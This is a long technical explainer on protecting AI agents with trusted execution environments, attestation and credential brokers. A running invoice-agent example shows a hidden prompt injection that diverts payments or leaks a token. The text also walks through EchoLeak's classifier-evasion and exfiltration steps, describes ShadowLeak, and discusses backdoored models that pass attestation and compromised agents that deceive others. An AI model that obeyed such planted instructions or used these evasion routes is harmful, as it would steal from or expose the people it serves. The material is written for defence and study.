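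A TEE hides prompts from the provider only if the service decrypts them inside the TEE. If the provider instead decrypts them at the entrance to its network and forwards the plaintext, it can read every prompt, though the TEE could still protect the weights. A customer told that a model "runs in a TEE" should therefore ask where the encrypted connection ends.

An attacker can also get the weights through the key management service. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy on their key to accept his own requests, and decrypts the weights without accessing the TEE. An agent with rights to manage that account could do the same. The owner can run the key service on separate machines or inside the TEE, but then has to build and secure it.

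The hardware for such services can already be rented. By 2025, both Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s, according to Chrapek and colleagues. Forough and colleagues cite a survey by the market research company IDC in which 18% of more than 600 IT leaders said their organisations used confidential computing in production, and another 57% were testing it. The same paper describes TEEChat, a research system that runs private chats on Azure's confidential virtual machines and adds little delay with models above 30 billion parameters. These examples concern models that answer prompts, but Forough and colleagues found far less work on protecting an agent's tools and long-term memory.

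### A small enclave or a whole virtual machine

The trusted computing base of a system is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. A flaw in any part of it may expose the secrets, so security engineers try to keep it small. An SGX enclave can be very small. The invoice company could use one to run a program that only holds the payment key and signs requests, leaving the operating system outside. An attacker who took over that operating system still couldn't read the key from the enclave's memory.

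An agent is much harder to fit into an enclave because it needs a language runtime, libraries for reading documents, network connections and often a command line. SGX limits the amount of protected memory, and entering and leaving an enclave takes time. SGX also can't extend its protection to a GPU without a separate GPU TEE. A library such as Gramine lets unmodified programs run in an enclave, but Chrapek and colleagues still found SGX considerably harder to use than TDX for complex software.

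When Llama2 ran on one processor without a GPU, SGX reduced throughput or speed by about 5 to 6%. TDX reduced it by about 6 to 11%, partly because TDX uses a virtual machine, which adds some overhead. On a server with two processors, overhead rose to between 12 and 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX.

A confidential virtual machine can hold the whole agent without changes to its code, but it also encloses a complete operating system with all its services and libraries. A TEE doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside it, and an agent that opens attachments from strangers gives attackers a regular way to reach those flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only what the program needs. That is practical for a program that only loads and runs a model, but a general-purpose agent needs many more tools.

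Designers have also tried to shrink the protected part of the language model. TEESlice, for instance, keeps only the layers that reveal private information inside the TEE and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU. Such divisions are easy to get wrong. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on systems that reused precomputed secret values to speed up this kind of split. The attack recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

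SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels inside a single virtual machine, and the table of page owners records what each level may do with each page. The virtual machine's owner can run a small security module at the highest level and the operating system, with the agent, at a lower one. The module can then hold a key in pages that the operating system can't read, even if an attacker controls its kernel. Many simpler setups run the operating system at the highest level, where an agent that gains control of the kernel can read everything in the virtual machine.

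## What remote attestation proves, and what it leaves unproved

Suppose the invoice company rents a confidential virtual machine for its agent but keeps the payment token in its own key service. The agent's program requests the token over the network. A dishonest host could run the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and read its memory, or send the request from a program of its own. Before the key service releases the token, it needs evidence of what is running at the other end of the connection. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a report that the hardware signs.

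### The parties

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, give each party in this exchange a name:

- The *attester* produces the evidence. Here it is the confidential virtual machine, together with the security processor that measures it.
- The *verifier* compares the evidence with what it expects.
- The *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow. Here it is the company's key service.
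- The *endorser* vouches for the hardware. AMD does this with certificates.
- The *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements. Here it is the company's own developers, who built the image.

One machine can have several roles. For example, the company's key service also acts as the verifier. If the verifier is separate, the relying party can forward each report to it, which the document calls the background-check model. In the passport model, the attester sends its report to the verifier and gets a signed result that it can show to several services. This saves work for an agent that uses many services, but the result doesn't reflect changes made after the report.

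### From random number to payment token

With AMD's SEV-SNP, the exchange can go as follows:

1. The key service sends a nonce, here a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The agent's program generates a new key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The program hashes the nonce and the public key together and asks the security processor for a report containing the hash.
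4. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the machine's security settings, and signs the report with its attestation key.
5. The program sends the report and the public key to the key service.
6. The key service checks the report, encrypts the payment token with the public key and sends it back.

```
D      = H(nonce ‖ public key)
report = measurement, firmware versions, settings, D, signature
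reply  = Encrypt(public key, payment token)
```

The host carries all these messages but can't decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves the TEE. The key service uses a nonce rather than a timestamp because many TEEs have no trusted clock.

The key service checks the signature by following a chain of certificates. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key. The chip derives its attestation key from secrets fused into it at the factory and from its firmware versions. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and someone who knows the key for one version can't compute the key for another.

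This exchange fixes a weakness of the ordinary vault, where an attacker who copies the agent's login credential can fetch the token from any machine. With attestation, the agent needs no stored credential, and a program on another machine can't obtain a report with the right measurement. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* recommends this arrangement for AI agents. Under its proposal, key services would release API credentials only after attestation, and identities that last seconds or minutes would replace static API keys.

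### What each check prevents

A genuine signature proves little unless the key service also checks the contents of the report.

| Check | What an attacker can do if the key service skips it |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to AMD's root key, of which the service has its own copy | Sign an invented report with his own key and supply invented certificates |
| AMD hasn't revoked any of the certificates | Use an attestation key that AMD knows to be compromised |
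| The signature matches the report | Change the measurement in a genuine report |
| The firmware is recent enough | Run old firmware with a known flaw, then use the flaw to read the token |
| Debugging is off | Start the right program in debug mode and inspect its memory |
| The measurement is on the approved list | Run his own program in a genuine TEE and receive the token there |
| D includes the nonce | Present an old report again |
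| D includes the public key | Send a genuine report with his own public key and decrypt the token himself |
| The report comes from the expected privilege level | Use a report from the guest's operating system to impersonate the security module above it |

An old report is useful only to an attacker who has the matching private key, which he might have taken from an earlier copy of the agent before the company shut it down. The nonce forces him to obtain a new report, which he can't do without a running TEE that passes the other checks.

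The company has to remove the measurements of vulnerable versions of its agent program from the approved list. Suppose it finds a flaw in version 3 and installs version 4, but leaves version 3's measurement on the list. An attacker who controls the host can start version 3, which passes every check and receives the token, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this attack, which is called "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

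Even specialists make mistakes in attestation protocols. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that the quality of protocols for adding attestation to TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, "varies significantly", and mentions known replay, relay and diversion attacks. In a relay attack, an attacker forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's answer as his own.

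### What a valid report establishes

If every check succeeds, the company knows that a genuine AMD processor, with the reported firmware and settings, launched a virtual machine from exactly the measured bytes. It also knows that software in that virtual machine supplied D after the key service had created the nonce. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that nobody else can sign with the attestation key, which Shen and Qin showed to be false on AMD's Milan processors.

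The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. The measurement is taken at launch and, like the values in a TPM's registers, does not change if an attacker hijacks the agent later.

The measurement also identifies the software without showing that it works correctly. If the agent's program has a bug that pays every invoice twice, its report is still valid. And the report doesn't show which software in the virtual machine supplied D, so malicious code that has gained access to the reporting interface could supply its own public key.

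### What an agent uses that the launch measurement misses

Launch measurements work best for programs whose behaviour depends mainly on their code. An agent's behaviour also depends on text and services that reach it later:

| What the invoice agent uses | Does the launch measurement cover it? |
|---|---|
| The kernel and the agent's program | Yes, if they are in the launch image or on a disk that the image checks against a hash |
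| The system prompt and the payment policy | Only if the image contains them or their hashes |
| Tools that it downloads when it starts | Only if the image contains their hashes |
| Model weights that it loads from storage | Only if the image contains their hash |
| A model that it reaches through another company's API | No |
| Emails, invoices and retrieved documents | No |
| Its conversation history and saved notes | No |

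Downloaded tools are a particular risk because the same image could start twice with the same measurement and run different tools each time. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that some package managers don't require signatures on Model Context Protocol (MCP) packages, and that MCP servers could install more software while running.

When an agent uses an outside provider's model, the attestation report can cover the code that sends the request, and that code can check that it has reached the provider's server. But the provider chooses which model answers and could replace it without changing the invoice company's measurement.

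Attestation doesn't replace the monotonic counter for saved notes either. Forough and colleagues warn that an agent may appear correctly attested while working from old state that an attacker has restored.

The consortium claims that running tool servers in attested TEEs prevents "tool poisoning", in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into a tool or its description. This setup can stop a host from altering an approved tool, but Forough and colleagues point out that an attested tool may still return harmful instructions. If the tool's author wrote those instructions before anyone measured the tool, attestation confirms only that the host delivered them unchanged.

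### Compromise before the measurement

The same problem affects the model and the agent's program. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. If the company downloads the weights and records their hash as the expected value, every later report will match. Forough and colleagues say that such a model "will attest correctly" and run faithfully inside the TEE while producing manipulated output.

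An attacker can also tamper with the program while the company builds it. Attackers who stole Nx's publishing token released malicious packages under the genuine name. If the company's build included such a package, the developers would compute the expected measurement from the infected image. An attacker can also compromise the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed that a build process for SGX enclaves downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

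In all of these cases, the attacker gets the key service to release secrets to their own code without attacking the TEE itself. Attestation can only confirm that the host runs approved software, so someone has to examine that software before its hash goes on the approved list.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Attestation can also help people who use an agent that someone else runs. Many developers say that a guardrail checks their agent's inputs, tool calls and answers, but users can't see whether it runs. Developers may not want to publish the whole agent, since its prompts can be trade secrets. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prove that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent, in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

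Their design puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts, and the wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. Everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the wrapper. When a user sends an input x and the agent produces a response r, the wrapper requests a report that contains a commitment to both:

```
d = H(x, r)
```

The user works out the expected measurement from the wrapper's published source code, recomputes d from the question x and the answer r, and checks the report's signature. If everything matches, the measured wrapper produced r in answer to x. The report doesn't reveal the private agent.

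Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. OpenClaw could reach its underlying model, GPT-5.1, only through a small server that ran inside the enclave and applied the guardrail. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

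To test the verification, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The checks detected every change. This shows that the researchers had put the hashes and signatures together correctly, but they didn't test whether a hostile agent could get around the guardrail from inside the enclave.

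The enclave made both the guardrails and the agent slower:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer to a question from the safety test set | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Answer to a question from the factual test set | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the first two rows, but the mean of all four is 30%. Times varied a lot between requests, so the exact percentages matter less than their rough size. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. A person chatting with the agent would hardly notice that delay, unlike the four more seconds of fact-checking.

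The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without a TEE. The researchers say it needs the larger machine because the whole guardrail system, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in the enclave's memory. Over a 30-day month, the larger server costs about $138 and the small one about $7.50, a difference that is large for a hobbyist's chatbot but very small for a company that pays suppliers.

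### Proof of execution is not proof of safety

The guardrails made many mistakes in these tests. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but failed to recognise 39% of the true ones. A valid proof for Llama Guard therefore shows a user that the agent's answer went through a check that missed almost half of the unsafe examples in testing.

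The guardrail has to be public so that users can compute its measurement. A dishonest developer can therefore practise on a private copy until harmful answers get through, instead of relying on chance. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. They warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Because most users can't judge a guardrail from its code, they suggest that users ask for guardrails that researchers have tested and recommended.

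Their implementation leaves other things to trust:

- **The private agent.** The wrapper loads it after the measurement. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which can't execute by themselves, but the public wrapper must then contain every tool and be free of exploitable flaws.
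- **The outside models.** GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers. The proof covers the code that sent text to Llama Guard and applied its verdict, but the user has to trust the outside service to have run Llama Guard at all.
- **The question.** In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token and receives an attested "No". This version left x out of the commitment. A developer who relays the messages could send the agent a different question and return its genuine, attested answer.

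### How far more measurement can go

Developers can close some of these gaps by measuring more. The launch image can contain the expected hashes of the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools and the payment policy, and the measured program can load only what matches them. The measurement then covers all of them. Alternatively, the program can list the hashes of what it has loaded and include a hash of the list in D. The list is easier to change, but the verifier has to trust the measured program to list the hashes correctly.

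For the invoice company, this would reveal whether the host had swapped the model or a tool had changed overnight. Running Llama Guard inside an attested environment would also remove the need to trust an outside service, but it would require a larger machine. Jin and colleagues mention a related system, attestable audits, which lets users verify that the model they are talking to has passed a particular set of safety tests.

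Measuring more of the system takes more maintenance, because even correcting a typo in the prompt changes a hash and requires a new entry on the approved list. With SEV-SNP, the verifier can instead accept any image signed with a named key. The company then doesn't have to track every version, but anyone who steals the signing key can approve a malicious one.

Publishing the source code lets outsiders check the program as well, provided they can confirm that this code produces the measurement. This requires a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. A timestamp in the file or a library whose version isn't fixed can make the files differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave image. Several parties can then build it independently and compare results to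 detect tampering on one party's build machine. The comparison doesn't reveal malicious code in a shared library, because that code is in every party's build.

A hash is less informative when people can't examine what it stands for. If a developer keeps the system prompt secret and publishes only its hash, users can tell when the prompt changes but not what it says. Model weights are a harder case, because even someone with the complete file can't rule out a hidden behaviour by reading billions of numbers. Forough and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records of how a model was trained and fine-tuned, and checking it before deployment, both of which happen outside the TEE's own measurement.

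An approved list can't cover material that arrives while the agent runs. The agent's program could hash each invoice and record the hash before the model reads it, as measured boot does for each program before it runs. The record would help investigators later if it survived. But the verifier has no expected hash for an invoice that nobody has seen before. The Confidential Computing Consortium confirms that a platform cannot measure a confidential workload while it runs, so the host can't watch for an attack either. Someone would still have to decide whether the invoice contains an attack, as they would without a TEE.

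## A compromised agent inside a trusted execution environment

The approved list of measurements lets the invoice company decide which program receives its payment token, but neither the list nor the rest of the TEE controls what that program does with the token afterwards.

A sandbox protects a machine from an untrusted program, while a TEE protects a program from a machine that the program's owner doesn't trust. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, call the TEE's approach "reverse sandboxing". They write that confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs can't directly control an agent's behaviour. An agent in a TEE can send emails, call tools and connect to servers as it could on an ordinary machine.

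A company that wants protection in both directions therefore needs a sandbox as well. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which over 75% of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without runtime isolation. A TEE alone wouldn't have blocked those commands, because they would have run inside it.

### A hidden instruction in an attested machine

Suppose the company has set everything up correctly. The invoice agent runs in a confidential virtual machine with an approved measurement, and its model runs on a confidential GPU. The key service has checked the attestation report and released the payment token into the virtual machine's private memory. The agent's own program attaches the token to payment requests, so the agent is inside the boundary. Then the invoice with the white text arrives:

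1. The email reaches the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. The host carries the ciphertext but can't read or change it.
2. The agent's program decrypts the email in private memory and adds its text, including the hidden paragraph, to the model's context.
3. The GPU driver encrypts the context and sends it to the GPU. The authentication tag matches, because nobody has changed the text on the way.
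4. The model follows the hidden paragraph and requests a payment to the attacker's account.
5. The program attaches the token and sends the request to the payment provider over another encrypted connection. The provider accepts it.

If the hidden paragraph contains a request for the token instead, and one of the agent's tools can read the token, the program sends it to the attacker's server. That connection is encrypted too, so the host sees only the server's address and the amount of data.

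| Protection | What it did during the attack | Why the attack still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption | Hid the token and the invoice from the host | The agent's program reads its own memory in plaintext |
| Table of page owners | Kept the host from changing or replacing the agent's memory | The instruction arrived as ordinary data, which the program stored itself |
| Measurement and attestation | Confirmed that the approved program had started | The approved program made the payment |
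| Encrypted connections | Hid the messages from the host and the network | The agent chose what to send and to whom |

If the key service requested a new attestation report right after the false payment, the report would still pass every check, because the measurement covers only the launch.

The processor protects malicious code inside the virtual machine just as it protects the agent, because it treats both as part of the same protected program. If the program that opens PDF files has a flaw, a specially made invoice could exploit it to run code that searches the process's memory for the token.

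### Four classes of adversary

Forough and colleagues divide the attackers of an agent system into four classes. The table summarises what they say confidential computing can and can't guarantee against each class, and adds each attacker's position relative to the payment token.

| Adversary | What it can help guarantee | What it doesn't guarantee | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *External attacker*, who controls text the agent reads but no privileged software | Data that stays in the TEE remains hidden from the infrastructure | That the model resists malicious text or refuses a harmful plan | None at first, then the agent's own position if it obeys him |
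| *Co-tenant*, who runs another program on the same cloud machine | Stronger isolation than an ordinary virtual machine, and partial protection against direct reads of memory | That nothing leaks through timing, shared caches or similar side effects | Outside, usually without permission to send the agent requests |
| *Infrastructure operator*, who controls the hypervisor, scheduling and storage | Confidential prompts, weights and memory inside the TEE, and execution of the measured code | That the service stays available, that saved data is current, or that data is safe once it leaves the TEE | Host administrator |
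| *Compromised agent*, which works with other agents and deceives them | Proof of each agent's program, and authenticated messages between agents | That an authenticated agent is honest, or that trust in one agent extends to others it relies on | Outside if it has its own TEE, inside if it shares the invoice agent's process or controls its operating system |

Confidential computing mainly protects against the infrastructure operator. The attacker who sends the false invoice is an outsider who starts with no access to the token. He gains the agent's access when the model follows his instructions.

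One person can also belong to two classes. A cloud employee who can't read the virtual machine's memory can still email the agent an invoice, as anyone can. A hidden paragraph in the invoice could tell the agent to write the token to an unencrypted file on a disk the employee controls. If the agent complied, he would get the token even though the hardware kept him out of the agent's memory.

Forough and colleagues illustrate the threat from a co-tenant with LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one customer reconstruct another's entire conversation with a model from data left in shared GPU memory.

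The fourth class applies only when agents work together. Suppose an attacker controls a second agent, which keeps the list of open orders. That agent can report an order that nobody placed, and the invoice agent will pay the matching false invoice. Attestation will still confirm that the message came from the approved order agent. Forough and colleagues point out that no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised. The authorisation passes from agent to agent as ordinary text, which any of them can change.

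The company could give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but Bodea and colleagues measured a startup time of about 18 seconds for each one and put AMD's limit at about 500 per server. A company with many agents has a reason to put several in one virtual machine. By default, the hardware doesn't separate agents that share a virtual machine, so an agent that takes over the shared operating system can read the others' secrets.

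### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the identifier CVE-2025-32711, let data leave through outputs that the system permitted. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered it, and the primary account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Copilot answers employees' questions with the help of material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything:

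1. The email had to get past a classifier that looks for prompt injections. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
2. Copilot also had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and repeated the instructions under headings on common topics, such as employee leave.
3. When an employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot placed the email in the model's context beside internal documents. The email told the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image.
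4. Copilot normally removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but it missed an alternative way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but one of these, belonging to Microsoft Teams, would fetch a page from any other address on request. The data reached the attacker's server that way.

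Anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and retrieved files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

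EchoLeak did not target a TEE deployment, and a TEE would not have stopped it. Copilot had permission to read the email and the internal documents, and the attacker did not read its memory from the host or replace its code. The answer containing the secret went to the employee's browser as usual, and the browser sent the request that leaked it. A TEE on Microsoft's servers would not have covered the browser. The attack would have failed if Copilot had removed the image, or if the Teams address had not contacted an unknown server.

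ShadowLeak, which the same 2026 analysis describes, is closer to the invoice agent. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the provider's server, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not record it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. This was also a demonstration, and there is no evidence of a public campaign.

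Willison (2025) calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The invoice agent has all three, and moving it into a TEE removes none of them.

### What the TEE still prevents

A TEE is still useful when an agent is compromised, because it blocks other ways to steal the same secrets. On an ordinary server, a dishonest cloud employee could copy the payment token straight from memory. With a TEE, he has to go through the agent, which may ignore his instructions or have no tool that can read the token. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 0.5% from the host and 1% through the agent. If the two are independent, a TEE that stopped every theft from the host would reduce the total chance from about 1.5% to 1%.

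A neighbouring tenant who breaks out of his own virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor faces the same barrier.

Attestation still prevents the host from substituting the agent's code. If someone who controls the host ran a modified agent that paid every invoice to their own account, the key service would not release the token to that agent.

Checking the disk against a hash also makes it harder for malicious code to survive a restart. If the code alters the agent's program on the disk, the kernel detects the change when it next reads that part of the file. The company can restore the approved program by restarting the virtual machine. However, restarting doesn't fix the original flaw or remove any false instructions the agent saved in its notes.

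### Malicious code in enclaves

The isolation of a trusted execution environment protects any program inside it, including a malicious one. Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019), in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, criticised Intel's threat model for assuming that enclave code is trustworthy. An application may load an enclave from another company. That enclave can start as a harmless loader, then fetch its real code and decrypt it in protected memory, where antivirus software can't inspect it.

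Malicious code in an SGX enclave can attack the surrounding application, because SGX stops the application from reading the enclave's memory but lets the enclave read and write the application's. Schwarz and colleagues used this access to make an application run their instructions with its own permissions, even though the application had no flaw. The complete attack took about 21 seconds on average. Some researchers had thought that malicious enclave code posed little danger, because an enclave can't call the operating system and has to ask the application to do so.

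The method relied on a particular feature of Intel's processors and on the memory that an SGX enclave shares with its application. A confidential virtual machine doesn't share the memory of a host application in this way, so the attack doesn't carry over directly. However, the host still can't inspect what runs inside the machine. If the invoice agent downloads a malicious tool into its confidential virtual machine, the host's antivirus software can't scan it.

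Later in 2019, *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (Crăciun, Felber and colleagues) described an attack at an earlier stage. Many companies build an enclave on one server and sign it on another, and malware can alter the enclave in between. The company then signs the altered version, which the researchers say practically nullifies SGX's integrity protection. They proposed two defences, one based on SGX and one on a blockchain. More recent work on confidential virtual machines assumes that an attacker may take over the operating system inside them.

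### What defenders can no longer see

Cloud security teams often use tools that run outside a virtual machine to search it for intruders. Such a tool has access to the hypervisor, so it can read the machine's memory and registers and pause the machine during the search. It might find malicious software that hides in the operating system, such as a rootkit. Because the tool runs outside the virtual machine, an intruder inside can't easily tamper with it.

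Fabian Schwarz and Rossow (2024), in *00SEVen*, call confidential virtual machines "a double-edged sword" because they block inspection from outside the virtual machine. The processor cannot distinguish a security team's tool from a spying operator's, so it blocks both. The owner can run a tool inside the virtual machine instead, but an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify its results.

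*00SEVen* puts a small inspection program at SEV-SNP's highest privilege level, above the operating system, where a rootkit can't alter it. The owner connects to this program over an encrypted, attested channel and can then read memory and registers or pause the system.

*TETD* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2025) takes a different approach for Intel TDX, arguing that software at the highest privilege level is a single point of failure. Its inspection program has its own memory and virtual processor, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the virtual machine. The hypervisor blocks access to that memory while the program is idle and pauses everything else in the virtual machine during an inspection. The system slowed benchmarks by 0.1% to 6.8%.

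*TETD* relies on the hypervisor to carry out these steps correctly. A malicious hypervisor could leave the inspection program exposed to the intruder, although TDX would still stop the hypervisor from reading the memory. Both designs assume that the intruder and the cloud operator don't work together. If they did, the operator could give the intruder time to remove the evidence before an inspection.

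These tools work best against malicious software. Obeying a hidden paragraph doesn't change the invoice agent's program or operating system, so a search for rootkits finds nothing. An investigator could copy the model's context from memory, but would have to do so before the program cleared it and then recognise the paragraph as an attack.

Network monitoring has a similar limit. A monitoring tool outside the TEE can detect that the agent has contacted an unfamiliar server, but it can't be used to read what the agent sent. The company could have a proxy decrypt the traffic for inspection, but whoever controls the proxy could then read the payment token.

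### A log inside the boundary

A record of what the agent read and requested would help an investigator more than a copy of its memory. If the host keeps this record, the operator can read or change it. If the agent's program keeps it, malicious code in that program can falsify it.

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that keeps the log inside the confidential virtual machine but outside the agent. Agents run at a low privilege level and have no direct network access. They must go through Omega's more privileged software to query the model, call a tool or contact another agent. That software checks each tool call and each message between agents against a policy and records the decision. It also logs when agents start and stop, which tasks they receive and what results they produce.

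Omega stores the log on a disk that the host controls, so it uses authenticated encryption and a monotonic counter to protect the entries against changes and replay. When Omega returns a result to a user, it includes the relevant part of the log. Attestation lets the user check that a genuine copy of Omega produced it.

With such a log, the invoice company could see which invoice the agent processed before it requested a payment to an unknown account. The company could then search for other payments to that account and remove any false notes the agent had saved. But the log may contain suppliers' bank details and passages from confidential documents, so the company has to restrict who can decrypt it.

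The prototype doesn't use the hardware privilege levels that are meant to keep agents away from the logging software, so an important part of the design is untested. Bodea and colleagues separately measured how long it takes to switch between levels and estimated that switching would add at most 0.03% to the agent's running time, but their experiments don't show whether the isolation would protect the log from malicious code in an agent. The host can also delete the log from its disk, so the company should send a copy of each entry to another machine as soon as Omega writes it.

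## Keeping secrets and permission checks outside the agent

Omega's privileged software keeps a log and also allows or blocks each tool call, and the agent can't override it. A company that can't reliably stop its agent from obeying hidden instructions can use the same design for its secrets, by putting the secret and the permission check in a separate program that the agent can call but not alter.

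### The reference monitor

Security engineers call a program that checks every request before it takes effect a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies three classic requirements to a monitor for tool calls:

- *Always invoked.* Every request passes through the monitor, and no other route leads to the protected resource.
- *Tamper-resistant.* The agent can't change the monitor's code, rules or records.
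- *Small enough to verify.* People can examine the monitor closely enough to be confident that it applies its rules correctly.

A company can easily break the first requirement by accident. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell startup files, .env files and configuration files that any user could read. If one of these files holds an old copy of the payment token, the agent can contact the payment provider directly and the monitor never receives the request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds that many agent frameworks still direct developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. When the invoice company moves its token behind a monitor, it should therefore have the provider issue a new token and cancel the old one.

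Agents with a command line are harder to monitor. Most monitors rely on structured requests that name their target, but a shell command can start a script that opens files and sends data over the network. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that watches system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system, and translates them into actions such as reading, copying and uploading. The invoice agent doesn't need a command line, so the company can withhold one.

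The third requirement is the hardest to meet in full. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has computer-checked mathematical proofs. The proofs don't cover the code that translates the policy, the connection to the tools, or the compiler. Many agent products instead use a second language model to review commands. It may catch a strange request that no rule covers, but nobody can verify it with such proofs, and the text it reviews could mislead it as well as the agent.

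### A credential broker, step by step

A credential broker is a reference monitor that also holds the secret. It makes authorised requests for an agent that never sees the credential. Docker's proxy is a simple example, and Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a stricter one. With a broker of this kind, the invoice agent would make a payment as follows:

1. The agent names a credential and the kind of request it wants to make. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a handle, which is a reference that works only in the current session.
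2. The agent sends the handle and the payment's details.
3. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so another program can't pose as the agent. It also checks that the handle is still valid, that the request isn't a repeat of an old one, and that the agent is within its quota.
4. The broker checks the destination and the operation against the permission it granted. It refuses any login header that the agent has supplied.
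5. The broker checks that the body of the request has the permitted form. The company's own rules on payees and amounts belong here.
6. The broker inserts the token and sends the request.
7. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, passes the rest to the agent and records the decision in a log.

The request in step 2 can be very short:

```
handle:    h-4d7f
supplier:  208
invoice:   1047
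amount:    €4,200
```

The agent's request to the broker contains no token, web address or account number. The broker takes the web address from its own settings and the account number from the company's list of suppliers, so a hidden paragraph in an invoice can't supply either.

Jin, Guo and Cheung use a different method for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote servers. Their broker logs in itself, checks that it has reached the right server, and runs only commands that match an approved template. If the broker only held the private key and signed every login the agent requested, the agent would have an open channel to the server and could run any command there. A company can combine these checks with a non-exportable key, so that the hardware protects the key and the broker controls what is signed.

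In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic. On 27 September 2026 they ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs, and all gave the result they had specified in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded, although the credential did not appear in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request headers that the code could see. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential.

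This was a small test by the vendor. It also turned up a configuration error. The broker put a key in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address. The connection failed, but no secret leaked.

### Where a broker fails

The echo services received no credential because the broker attaches it only to requests for a configured destination. But a configured destination can return the credential, for example in an error message that quotes the whole request. The broker can search replies for the credential, but this fails if the service has encoded it differently or split it into parts. A safer broker for the invoice company would return only the fields the agent needs, such as a status ("paid" or "refused") and a payment number.

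A permitted service can also answer with a redirect to another address. If the broker follows the redirect with the token still attached, whoever controls that address gets the token. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking such redirects, but they didn't test them or an attack through a compromised destination.

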